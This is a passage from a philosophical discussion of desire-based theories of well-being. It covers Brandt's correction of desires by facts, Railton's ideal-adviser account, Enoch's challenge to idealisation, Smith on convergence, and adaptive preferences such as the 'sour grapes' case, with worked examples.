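He then has to represent the relevant facts to himself repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper imagines a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who isn't very worried because that is so far off. Seeing the statistics once probably won't change what he wants. Under Brandt's procedure, he would repeatedly imagine the illness and the fear in detail, presumably including when he wants a cigarette.

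Brandt did not allow the person to rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificial states such as induced relaxation, because these could introduce other people's values. A doctor may tell a smoker how many smokers die of lung cancer, but she may not call the habit disgusting or pay him to stop.

### The professor's case

One of Brandt's examples is a Harvard professor who is appalled at the thought of leaving. Suppose another university has offered him a good job. He should first check whether his reluctance is intrinsic. Brandt counts a desire as intrinsic if it would persist when the person put its probable consequences out of his mind. If the professor only fears losing his laboratory, he can stop worrying when he learns the new one is better. But leaving might still seem dreadful to him.

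He can then ask where the dread came from. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* lists several sources of mistaken desires that Brandt recognised. Some desires rest on false beliefs. People pick up others from their culture without experiencing the thing itself, as when someone looks down on a low-prestige job he would enjoy. They also generalise from untypical cases, as when a single bite makes someone afraid of all dogs. Severe childhood deprivation can also produce desires, such as a drive to get rich in someone who grew up poor. The professor may have spent years among colleagues who pity anyone who leaves. Perhaps his only friend who left was miserable because of a divorce rather than the move.

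Brandt thought people learn many desires by association and can unlearn them in three ways. The professor could use counterconditioning, linking the thought of leaving with pleasant facts about the new job, such as a lighter teaching load. He could use inhibition, thinking about leaving repeatedly, without anything bad happening, until the thought no longer alarmed him. Or he could use discrimination, reminding himself how his move differed from his friend's. If his reluctance faded, it would be irrational and give him no reason to stay. But if he still hated the idea of going because he loved the place where he had worked for thirty years, his desire to stay would be rational and would count as a reason.

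This procedure seems well suited to the instability problem. Suppose the professor wants to leave on Monday, after lunch with someone who moved and is happy, but wants to stay on Thursday, after walking past the library where he wrote his first book. He has learnt nothing in between, but different facts are on his mind. Once he had taken in all the facts, no lunch or walk could remind him of anything he had overlooked. A corrective theorist can therefore say that his corrected preference is steady even while his actual one changes back and forth.

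Brandt's standard is weaker than this suggests, though. As Sennett points out, a desire counts as rational if it isn't irrational to have it, and lacking it may not be irrational either. The professor's wish to stay and his wish for a change could therefore both be rational. He would then have to decide by their relative strength, which could still vary from Monday to Thursday.

### The same facts, imagined differently

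Even a person who has all the facts may not arrive at a single set of desires. Velleman argues that someone can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these representations can produce different desires. Suppose that of the thirty people who left the professor's department, twenty were glad they did and ten were sorry. He can dwell on the fact that most were glad or that a third were sorry. He can also read the figures in a table or imagine one of the ten sitting alone in a rented flat. None of these misrepresents the facts, but he might be willing to leave after reading the table and unwilling after imagining the flat.

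Experiments on the wording of descriptions support Velleman. In *Goodness*, Geurts describes a 1987 study in which people who read that ground beef was "75% lean" rated its quality and taste more highly than people who read that it was "25% fat", although the two descriptions are equivalent. In a study the following year, the effect was weaker but still present after people had tasted the beef. Eating is probably the most vivid way to learn about food, so vividness apparently reduces the influence of wording but doesn't remove it.

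Brandt could reply that each group saw only one description, whereas his procedure would include both. Anyone who reads both labels can work out that they describe the same beef, and the employee who gave different answers about dental cover could compare the two versions of her form. This reply is good when there are only a few descriptions and each is easy to translate into the others. It helps the professor less, because he has no rule for imagining thirty outcomes fairly. If he spends equal time on each person, the ten unhappy ones may still be easier to picture, and picturing everyone less vividly would conflict with Brandt's requirement that he imagine the outcomes as vividly as possible.

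Sennett raises the related problem that Brandt rejects relaxation as a method but keeps repetition, vividness and good timing, although none of these adds a fact. Some of the therapies Brandt learnt from combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success doesn't show that facts would work alone. Sennett also thinks Brandt has no argument that his procedure corrects desires instead of disrupting them. Someone could ruin his favourite meal for himself by imagining its digestion every time he sat down to eat. Everything he imagined would be true, but he wouldn't have discovered that he was wrong to like the meal.

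### Desires that survive through habit

The opposite problem is that some desires persist however well a person knows the facts. Brandt admits that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and that these count as rational on his definition. Sennett applies this to a man who eats compulsively although he understands the danger, and to an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If no amount of reflection would weaken their desires, those desires are rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett finds this unacceptable because the men's behaviour seems clearly irrational.

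Brandt could say that neither man has really taken the facts in. But if the only evidence for this is that their desires persist, no desire could count against his theory. Piper makes a similar point about the man who grew up poor and wants to be rich. Reflecting on his childhood might strengthen the desire, because he could congratulate himself on how far he had come. Or the desire might be so much a part of his character that reflection could not remove it.

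A desire's survival after correction by the facts is therefore weak evidence that it should guide anyone. A corrective theorist wants desires that stay the same because the person has seen all the facts, but some desires will stay the same because he acquired them in early childhood, and these would guide him just as steadily.

Sennett discusses Norman Daniels's suggestion of using stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires. These might cure the alcoholic, but drugs or a system of rewards could also cure the professor of loving Harvard. A theorist would therefore need a standard other than whether a desire can be changed to decide which desires are clearly mistaken. Sennett also mentions the possibility of calling a desire rational only if the facts would create or strengthen it, and treating one that they don't affect as neither rational nor irrational. The alcoholic's craving would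 then no longer count as rational, but a baby's desire for milk and a father's love for his children might not either.

It is also hard to know how the procedure would affect a desire before trying it. Brandt calls a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this is still a claim about an imaginary situation, so Brandt hasn't separated desires that would fade from those that could conceivably fade. The objection seems too strong, since a sugar lump would dissolve in tea and a pebble wouldn't, even if nobody ever drops either in. But people can tell sugar from a pebble by looking, whereas they often can't tell by introspection which of their desires would fade.

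Many choices also come only once, and the professor may never get another offer like this one. Brandt sometimes seems to treat a person's strongest desire as whichever one he acts on. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that, on this reading, the professor could identify his strongest desire, and so correct it, only after deciding. The chapter allows that the difficulty disappears if he can tell how strong his desires are before acting. He usually can to some extent, but he would still have to finish reflecting before the offer expired.

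### Caviar for someone who doesn't like it

Even if the procedure works perfectly and produces one stable set of desires, the things a person would then want may be of no use to him as he is now. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin uses the example of caviar. A man might want it if he fully appreciated what it was like, but giving it to him now does him no good unless it is part of a plan to train his palate.

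Griffin's example undermines the reason for wanting a preference-based theory. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues that no single theory can do justice to both. Intuitively, a person's good should be able to move him, and he judges it better when he knows more. The caviar suggests how these intuitions can conflict, since the more a theorist adds to the person's knowledge, the less his corrected desires may have to do with what moves him now. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* likewise argues that each change to the simple desire theory seems necessary, but that together they cut the theory off from one of its main motivations.

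A theorist who corrects desires by facts can reduce the problem by requiring less information, as Brandt did, but even modest knowledge can give people tastes they don't yet have. Railton revises the theory to consider what an informed person would want for his uninformed self, and the informed person presumably wouldn't want that self to be served caviar.

### Leaving desires uncorrected

Corrective theorists assume that fulfilling an ill-informed desire does a person no good, but the simplest argument for this is weak. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes someone who wants a wrench only because he falsely believes it will do a certain job. Getting the wrench doesn't benefit him, but he wanted it only as a means, so a desire theorist has nothing to correct.

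Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends actual desires in a harder case. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted and will make him ill. Heathwood assumes here that the man wants to quench his thirst for its own sake. Heathwood agrees that drinking would be bad for the man all things considered, because his life would go worse than if he didn't drink. But he denies that drinking would be bad in itself, because in the minutes before the illness the man would be better off than if he had stayed thirsty.

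Suppose his thirst has a strength of 5, and the illness would frustrate his desires to be free of pain (8), to finish his walk (4) and to sleep that night (3). If he drinks, the total is 5 − 15 = −10. If he doesn't, the total is 15 − 5 = 10. A theory that counts his actual desires therefore implies that he shouldn't drink, even though quenching his thirst would have some value.

The same reasoning applies when the person already knows the facts. A patient may know that he needs a filling and still be desperate to avoid the drill. Brandt would have him picture the toothache until he wanted to go to the dentist, and would have to call his aversion rational if it survived this exercise. Heathwood only has to point out that the toothache will frustrate more desires than the drilling would.

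Heathwood also gives little weight to where a desire came from. He imagines buying a vacuum-powered haircut device because of a late-night advertisement. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, his concurrentism implies that it does him no good. But if he is pleased with it and stays pleased, he thinks it benefits him, however manipulative the advertisement was. If he couldn't afford it, the cost counts separately against the purchase.

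This approach also seems better in the professor's case. Suppose his attachment to Harvard began as snobbery and would disappear if he thought hard about its origins, but he never does. If he stays and is glad every morning to be there, it is hard to believe that those years do him no good. He should leave if he would be gladder elsewhere, and Heathwood can say this too. The professor still needs information to predict how much each life would satisfy him, but not to decide which of his desires should count.

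Heathwood doesn't claim to have proved the theory. He suspects it is false, because it counts desires about things remote from a person's own life, such as the fate of a stranger on a train. But if he is right about the river, a theorist who wants to correct desires can't justify doing so just by pointing out that people often want things that harm them.

### How much variation the facts would remove

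Vivid reflection would probably help most with impatience. The man who planned to wait for two apples took one because it was in front of him. If he imagined both options equally vividly, he might compare two apples with one and wait. Sidgwick thought rational conduct required equal regard for every moment of one's life. Brandt can't add that requirement, because it isn't an established fact. If the man had imagined tomorrow as vividly as he could and still preferred one apple today, Brandt would have to call his preference rational.

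Learning more facts would help less with the father who kept changing his mind about dying for his children, since he knew the same things throughout. Full reflection might calm him, but it might also make him more generous when he pictured his children and more afraid when he pictured his death. Bykvist's philosopher and fiddler could also still disagree, since they differ in their ideals and not in what they know. Brandt evidently didn't think his procedure had solved the problem of changing desires, since he later turned to happiness instead.

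If the professor dreads leaving Harvard because of one friend's divorce and his colleagues' pity, his desire to stay is unusually well suited to correction by facts. Once he has corrected for those influences, he may discover that he would be content at either university and would come to prefer whichever he chose. He would then have learned all he could from the procedure and would still have to decide whether to accept the offer.

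## A dehydrated traveller and his better-informed self: the ideal adviser

Brandt's procedure might leave the Harvard professor wanting things that would do him no good as he is now, such as Griffin's caviar. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by treating the informed version of a person as an ideal adviser. On this view, a person's good depends on what the adviser would want the actual, ill-informed person to want.

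### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to feel better and settle his stomach, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help and even ease his homesickness.

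Railton imagines a version of Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows all the facts about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, including the relevant laws of nature, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he would like to drink himself. He knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids. He would probably want to want the fluids anyway, so they are good for Lonnie and the milk isn't.

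Tad, another traveller, is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, and Railton explains the difference by saying Tad's wants were closer to his interests. Tad may have known he was dehydrated, or he may just have been lucky. Lonnie's beliefs about his interests can't explain the difference, because he could be certain that milk was good for him and still feel terrible after drinking it.

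Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus, as his adviser, would have the wish, but the wish doesn't make the fluids good for Lonnie. Railton compares this to an expert who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The real chance explains the expert's judgement and doesn't depend on it.

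### What the adviser adds

The theory combines second-order desires with correction by facts, and each helps with a weakness in the other. Uncorrected second-order desires can rest on false beliefs. The man who wished to lose his sexual desires because he thought they came from the devil had a firm second-order desire, but his adviser would know if that belief were false.

Brandt's procedure counts a desire as rational if it survives any amount of reflection, which is a problem when the desire is an alcoholic's desire to drink. An adviser can wish that the alcoholic didn't have this desire even if no fact would remove it. Railton accepts that a person who learns what his adviser would want may still want the opposite. That person would still normally treat what he had learnt as a reason not to act on his desire.

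An adviser's wishes for his counterpart can also differ from his wishes for himself. In Railton's example, the fully informed adviser has no use for more information, but he may well want his ignorant counterpart to look for some.

Railton's theory also keeps some connection with what motivates people. When someone wonders whether a thing he wants is good for him, he usually suspects that he knows too little or that a few striking features have captivated him. He would worry less if he learnt that, after considering everything, he would still want himself to want it. The professor, for example, might be glad to hear from someone who had all the facts about both universities and cared how things went for him.

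### Knowing every possible life

Advising a person about her whole life is harder than advising her about which drink to choose, because the adviser apparently has to know what each life open to her would be like and then compare them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that anyone could do this. As Shemmer (2011) summarizes their objection in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, people who have led different lives experience the same event differently, so a fully informed person would have to see it from all their points of view at once, and some points of view exclude others. For example, a woman who has never left her village may find the annual fair dazzling partly because she has nothing to compare it with. An adviser who also knows what it is like to have lived in six capital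 cities can't see the fair that way.

The adviser might instead live the lives one after another. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his earlier example of first kisses, which shows why this fails. A person has many possible first kisses, but after she has experienced several, she can no longer experience the next as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Amnesia would help with this. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each first kiss as her first, and the villager can be dazzled by her fair. But the adviser can't compare lives she has forgotten, so she has to get her memories back at the end. She will then remember the fair as someone who has also lived in six capitals, and may find her old delight touching or embarrassing. We have no obvious reason to trust her later view of the fair over the one she had while she was there.

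The order in which she recovers the memories may also matter. Railton hopes to reach full information through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what the person wants. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a "big 'if'". Ten remembered lives can come back in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. If some of these orders would lead the adviser to prefer a different life, there is no single answer to what she would want.

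She wouldn't have to remember everything at once if she rated each life while living it and compared the ratings afterwards. But this is Bykvist's diagonal, on which each possible self rates the life he leads, and it needs no adviser. It also brings back the question of whether an 8 in one life means the same as an 8 in another.

Railton has a better reply, which is that the adviser doesn't have to live the lives at all. Doctors know that morphine relieves pain even if they have never taken it, and someone with a complete knowledge of psychology would know how much the villager would enjoy the fair. Paul would object that this isn't knowing what the fair is like for her, but it might be enough to rank the fair against something else. Railton even hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs could let him state his account without referring to the imaginary adviser. Then it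 wouldn't matter that nobody could be Lonnie-Plus, just as it doesn't matter to a physicist that nobody can build a frictionless slope.

This reply changes the theory, since Railton, like Sidgwick, required vivid knowledge. An adviser who only predicts how much the villager would enjoy each life also needs some reason to care about her enjoyment more than, say, her achievements. So Sobel and Rosati seem right that no adviser could know what every life is like to live, though their objection has much less force against an adviser who only has to choose between milk and water.

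### Whether the adviser is still the same person

Someone who had absorbed all this information might have little in common with the person she was advising. Rosati thinks that facts about a person's good should motivate that person to some degree. But if the person heard what her fully informed self wanted for her, she might reply that that self wasn't really her, and not care.

Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the adviser needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's point of view addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a better point of view. Lonnie wants to know how to feel better, so he has no reason to ignore Lonnie-Plus's answer just because they no longer share a sense of humour.

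This is a good reply if the adviser has changed only in ways that help to answer the question. But Rosati also worries that the process could give the adviser traits that nobody should defer to. In Shemmer's example, the adviser converts to a religion while becoming fully informed. The facts allow the conversion but don't require it. The adviser now wants the actual man to convert too, but the actual man has had no such experience and would be unreasonable to convert just because his adviser wants it.

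Railton recognises a general problem of this kind and compares it to an instrument disturbing what it measures. When a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, a physicist can correct the reading because she knows how much heat the thermometer absorbed. To correct the adviser's wishes in the same way, a theorist would have to know which of his new traits were distortions. The conversion involved no factual mistake, so she can't identify the distortions from the facts alone.

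Shemmer suggests that if the facts don't require the adviser's choice, the adviser can't justifiably want the actual man to do something unreasonable from the man's own point of view. This limit rules out the conversion. Shemmer thinks it also gives the only coherent and definite reading of Railton's theory, but he argues that the resulting account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

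### An adviser who wishes the person ill

The adviser might understand the actual person perfectly and still dislike him. Heathwood imagines a refined adviser who finds his counterpart's ignorance and poor taste pathetic. This adviser might think that if he were ever that uncultivated, someone should shoot him, or at least make him eat caviar anyway. The ideal adviser theory would then imply that being shot is good for the actual person.

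Railton asks what the adviser would want if he were in the actual person's place. An adviser who expected to wake up as Lonnie would presumably not want Lonnie to suffer, but he could still wish to be shot, because that is already a wish about what should happen to him if he were in that place. People have such wishes in real life, as when someone says he would rather be dead than end up like his father.

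An adviser who feels no contempt for the person can also want something that isn't good for him. Shemmer compares such an adviser to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish serves John and doesn't show that cleaning would be good for the neighbour. Similarly, an adviser with strong moral convictions might want his counterpart to give away most of his money. Doing so might be admirable, but that wouldn't show it was good for him.

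A theorist can require the adviser to have goodwill. Heathwood quotes Richard Arneson's version, in which the adviser's only aim is to advance the actual person's well-being. But then a person's good is whatever someone who wanted his good would want for him. That is true on every theory of well-being, so it doesn't explain what well-being is, as the theory was supposed to do.

Shemmer considers whether the theorist could describe the adviser's task without mentioning well-being. The adviser might start with what he wants for himself and remove anything the actual person wouldn't enjoy. If the adviser loves expensive wine but the actual person can't tell it from cheap wine, the adviser would remove it. But Shemmer thinks this relies on pleasure and well-being, which the theory is meant to explain.

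Perhaps the best hope is to treat goodwill as an emotion. We can recognise that a mother loves her son without having a theory of what is good for him, so a theorist could avoid the circle by requiring an adviser who feels this kind of love. But loving parents disagree about what to want for their children. One mother wants her son to be happy, while another wants him to make something of himself even if it makes him miserable. Two equally loving and well-informed advisers might disagree in the same way, and what was good for a person would then depend on the adviser's own ideals.

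Heathwood's theory doesn't need an adviser, since it counts the desires people actually have. Lonnie would like his stomach to settle whether or not anyone feels goodwill towards him.

### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why desire theorists should want to improve anybody's desires. His example, which Sobel discusses at length, is a man who checks the time on his watch. He has reason to change a dying battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery would be no reason to distrust it. Similarly, if desires make things good, Lonnie's craving should be enough to make the milk good for him. A theorist who prefers Lonnie-Plus's opinion seems to think that there was already a right answer and that Lonnie-Plus is better at finding it.

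A desire theorist could say that corrected desires give more believable results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks the correction is ad hoc unless the theory has a rationale for it beyond getting the right answers. He makes an exception for theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that defenders of corrected desires, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, have typically offered their theories as revisions of this kind, which makes Enoch's conclusion weaker than it first appears.

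Sobel's main answer is that information gives a person an accurate idea of the thing she wants. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps are meant only to let her taste each flavour as it really is, so the tester doesn't need to know which one should win.

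In the same way, a woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Sobel would say that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and that a desire based on accurate information is more truly a desire for its object. If desires are what matter, it seems reasonable to give special authority to those based on what their objects are actually like.

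Enoch also claims that only actual desires can keep a person's good from being alien to her. Sobel finds this implausible. Someone who has never tasted butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has no reason to feel alienated from it. Visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, even though the answer may give them desires they didn't have before.

This answer is convincing about ice cream. But Sobel accepts that the rationale supports an idealisation only to the extent that the idealisation gives the person an accurate forecast, and his 1994 paper had argued that nobody could have an accurate forecast of all the lives open to her. His answer to Enoch therefore works best for flavours, meals and perhaps marriages to particular people, and less well for whole lives, where people would most like advice.

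Railton could answer Enoch differently. He thinks facts about Lonnie make the fluids good and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts, so he can compare Lonnie-Plus to a watch with a new battery. But he must then explain why these facts, and not countless others about Lonnie, make up Lonnie's good. If he says that these are the facts that would move Lonnie-Plus, then the adviser's wishes determine what is good for Lonnie after all, and Enoch can ask his question again.

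### Murphy's return to actual desires

Murphy would leave out the correction. He argues that two rationales for moving from actual to hypothetical desires are flawed, including one about desires based on false beliefs, and concludes that desire theorists have no principled basis for the move.

Lonnie's case can support Heathwood, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and settle his stomach. Clear fluids would fulfil these desires, and milk would frustrate them. Like the person who wanted the wrench, Lonnie is mistaken only about the means. If he also wants the milk for its own sake, Heathwood's reasoning about the polluted river applies.

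Cases are harder when the person wants nothing that the new thing would provide. Sobel would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to eat any now, and he thinks it would still be good for him. A defender of actual desires can answer that Sobel already wants to eat things he enjoys and doesn't know pineapple is one of them. Sobel attributes an approach like this to Donald Hubin, who holds that a person's disappointment on getting something can be a sign that he never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel accepts that this approach makes theories based on actual desires much easier to believe.

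Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, points out that clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health, and asks how Railton would deal with something good in itself. In Zhuang's example, David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang assumes that listening to music is good in itself for David and asks how anyone could tell that his adviser would send him to the festival.

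Zhuang argues that if nobody but the adviser could tell, the theory rests on personal desires that it doesn't explain, and may be circular. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, but Railton wanted it to be independent of that. And if we can tell only because a fully informed David would love music, it isn't clear why that gives the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it, any reason to go.

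The charge of circularity seems too quick, since there can be a fact about how someone would react even if nobody else can predict it. The worry about a David who feels nothing is more serious, but it resembles the problem of the caviar, and Railton can answer it in the same way. An adviser who knew that David would be bored wouldn't send him. If David would be delighted once he got there, the adviser has a good reason to send him, but so does a concurrentist, because David will want to hear the music while he is hearing it, and going will therefore fulfil a desire he has at the time. This gives Murphy's side a good reply, since the theorist doesn't need an adviser to explain why the festival is good for David, even if an adviser would be useful for predicting what he will want.

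### Smith on whether rational people would agree

Some philosophers have hoped that full information and good reasoning would lead everyone to want the same things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains that "everyone" meant every possible person. If everyone alive happened to want only as much pleasure as possible, their agreement could be an accident, and people in some other possible world might all want something else.

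Smith expected agreement because people's desires tend to change when arguments change their beliefs about what is desirable. He thought these beliefs would converge as religious thinking declined and people reasoned better, and that their desires would then converge too.

Smith now considers this argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, who each try to make their views as coherent as possible and carefully examine the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, so they differ in their beliefs about what is desirable and in their desires. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to show that this philosopher started from a bad premise. But he can't identify the bad premise without knowing what is desirable, and he was supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners. In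 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counted as either without assuming what is desirable.

Smith still thinks that everyone has the same basic moral reasons, but he now argues for this differently. Ranking parasites by how well they live off their hosts requires no moral assumptions, and Smith thinks the same is true of ranking agents by how well they form beliefs about the world and act on them to get what they want. He hopes to use the idea of an ideal agent to work out what every agent capable of reflection has reason to do. Even if he succeeds, reasons that apply to every such agent are unlikely to settle whether one man would be better off in Oxford or in Sweden.

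The lack of agreement is a bigger problem for Smith than for Railton. Smith was defending objective morality, and he feared that without agreement, what was right would depend on what people happened to want. Railton's account of a person's good doesn't require everyone's adviser to want the same things. He expects similar people to have similar interests but allows that music may be good for one person and silence for another.

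Shinger and Shcanlon should still worry him. If two people can consider the same facts and arguments equally well and end up with different desires, two fully informed versions of the same person might do so too. A person could then have more than one adviser, and their advice could differ.

### Advisers at twenty and at sixty

On Railton's more exact definition, something is good for a person at a given time if it serves an interest based on facts about her and her circumstances at that time. He mentions this in a footnote and leaves aside how interests change over the years.

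A woman's adviser when she is twenty and her adviser when she is sixty would know the same things, including how she feels about her life at each age. They would agree about a lot. Both would want her to look after her teeth and learn to swim, but they might disagree about whether she should join a touring theatre company at twenty or train as a pharmacist.

Let the theatre offer 8 units of adventure and 2 of security, and pharmacy 2 of adventure and 7 of security. At twenty, she gives adventure a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3. At sixty, she has reversed the weights, and full information would not change them at either age. The theatre then scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 by her values at twenty, and the other scores follow in the same way:

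| | Theatre | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| By her values at twenty | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| By her values at sixty | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Railton has some reason to expect less disagreement than this. He observes that people with very different desires, for example about careers, usually have very different beliefs, and that their desires become more similar as their beliefs do. If full information alone determined a person's desires, her two advisers would agree. But everybody else's advisers would have the same information and therefore the same desires, so her good would depend very little on her own character. If her character does make a difference, as Railton thinks, then a change in it between twenty and sixty can change the advice.

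He could ask each adviser to imagine being in the other's place. The older adviser, imagining herself as a twenty-year-old who longs for adventure, would recommend the theatre, while the younger, imagining herself as a sixty-year-old who longs for security, would recommend pharmacy. The advisers would then agree about what is good for the woman at each age, but she would still have two answers to a single choice, the kind of relative verdict that Bykvist rejected.

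Her values at sixty may also depend on what she does at twenty. After forty years on tour, she might care as much about adventure as ever, and then her adviser at sixty would be glad she had joined the company. The table would be right only if she became a pharmacist, or if she would have grown more cautious in either career.

Pettigrew's weighted average would at least give her one answer. If the table is right whichever career she chooses, the average favours the theatre as long as her values at twenty get more than about 39 per cent of the weight. But neither adviser can learn from full information what the weight should be. If each set it by her own values, the younger one would probably choose a weight that favoured the theatre, and the older one a weight that favoured pharmacy.

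## A woman who does not want to learn to read: desires shaped by circumstances

The woman choosing between the theatre and the pharmacy got two answers because her values changed between twenty and sixty. Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels discuss a woman whose rural society has taught her not to want to read or write. Suppose she feels this way from fifteen to seventy. Her desire is then stable enough for any desire theorist, and she may also be glad to be someone who leaves reading to others. Yet most people would hesitate to conclude that illiteracy is good for her, because she might well have wanted to read if girls like her had gone to school.

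### The fox who stopped wanting grapes

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, gave desires of this kind their standard name, adaptive preferences. In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, and he rejects them only because he is convinced that he can't have them. The title chapter presents this as a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, but utilitarians can hardly justify denying him the grapes by citing a preference that the denial produced.

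Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, points out that the fable does not quite fit the problem. The fox is wrong about the grapes, and a corrective theorist could correct him by giving him one to taste. A fox who knew that they were sweet and had stopped wanting them would not be mistaken. The woman could resemble either fox. If she thinks reading damages the eyes, a doctor could change her mind, but if she knows what other people get from reading and has no wish for it, more facts may make no difference.

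Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which a person deliberately changes what she wants. A Stoic or a Buddhist may set out to want only what he can have. He has a desire about his desires, and he works to fulfil it. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has no such aim. A blind mechanism, which Elster calls a drive, brings his desires into line with his situation without his noticing. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and tries to love it is planning her character. If she finds one morning that running seems dull, she is more like the fox. Elster also came to think that he had overestimated how far people can plan their characters, since some states, such as spontaneity, become harder to reach when a person aims at them.

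Holton describes two objections that Elster draws from adaptation. The first is that if people adapted completely to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, so a theory based on satisfaction would give no reason to choose one policy over another. If a government were deciding whether to build a girls' school, for example, the girls would want the school if it existed and wouldn't miss it if it didn't. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he managed without them.

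### Whether such desires can measure well-being

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the problem to poverty. Sen argued that people who have long been poor or subordinate often learn to want only what they can realistically expect. A village with no clinic might then score higher on satisfied desires than a suburb whose residents want a better clinic. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that such desires can't measure how well people are doing. They proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read or stay healthy. Nussbaum also listed central capabilities that people should have whether or not they ask for them. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, summarises the objection as applied to poor women in the Global South and quotes the philosopher Serene Khader's remark that wants "can become deformed by bad circumstances".

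This is a better argument against using surveys than against desire theories. A survey covers only a few of a person's desires, and a desire theorist can agree that it misses the rest. Researchers may also mistake resignation for preference. A woman who takes badly paid work because there is no other work hasn't shown that she would turn down better pay. The objection counts against the theory itself only if illiteracy frustrates none of the woman's desires.

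Fehige and Wessels reply that not learning to read probably does frustrate some of the woman's desires, because literacy would serve other things she wants. Suppose her aversion to learning has a strength of 3, her desire to give her children the right dose of medicine has a strength of 6, and her desire not to be cheated when she sells her grain has a strength of 4. If reading would satisfy both desires, learning scores 10 − 3 = 7 and not learning scores 3 − 10 = −7. The theorist can recommend literacy without asking where the aversion came from, just as Heathwood could advise the thirsty man not to drink from the polluted river.

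The reply depends on the woman's society having shaped only some of her desires. If it has also taught her to leave medicine and money to her husband, and he handles both well, literacy would do much less for her. It would be odd if the case for her learning to read depended so heavily on her husband's competence. The theorist could add that she would come to love reading once she learnt, and would then favour her life as a reader more than she now favours her life without reading. On Bykvist's diagonal, that would suffice to make literacy better for her.

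### Is adaptation the real problem?

Donald Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are rational. A short man who gives up his dream of professional basketball and comes to love coaching has adapted to his options, and this seems wise. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. He admits it is hard to say how much reflection this requires. If a moment's thought is enough, almost any preference will pass, but if the person needs full information, the test has the same problems as the ideal adviser. The woman might also calmly and sincerely endorse her aversion to learning to read by standards she acquired along with it, like the man who blamed the devil for his sexual desires.

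Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling. Comparing the woman with other people supports his argument. A child who loves the violin because there happened to be one in the house has also come to want what was available, and nobody worries about her. Another woman might grow up beside a good free school and never want to read, simply because of her temperament. Her preference isn't adaptive, but anyone who thinks illiteracy is bad for the first woman will probably think it is bad for her too.

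The problem has two possible sources. One is that being unable to read is bad for people whatever they want, as an objective-list theorist would say. The other is that the woman's society treated her unjustly by denying her an education. A desire theorist can accept the second explanation without changing the theory, because a society can wrong someone without making her life go worse by the standard of her own desires. But this position is uncomfortable, since people usually object to denying girls an education partly because of what it does to the girls.

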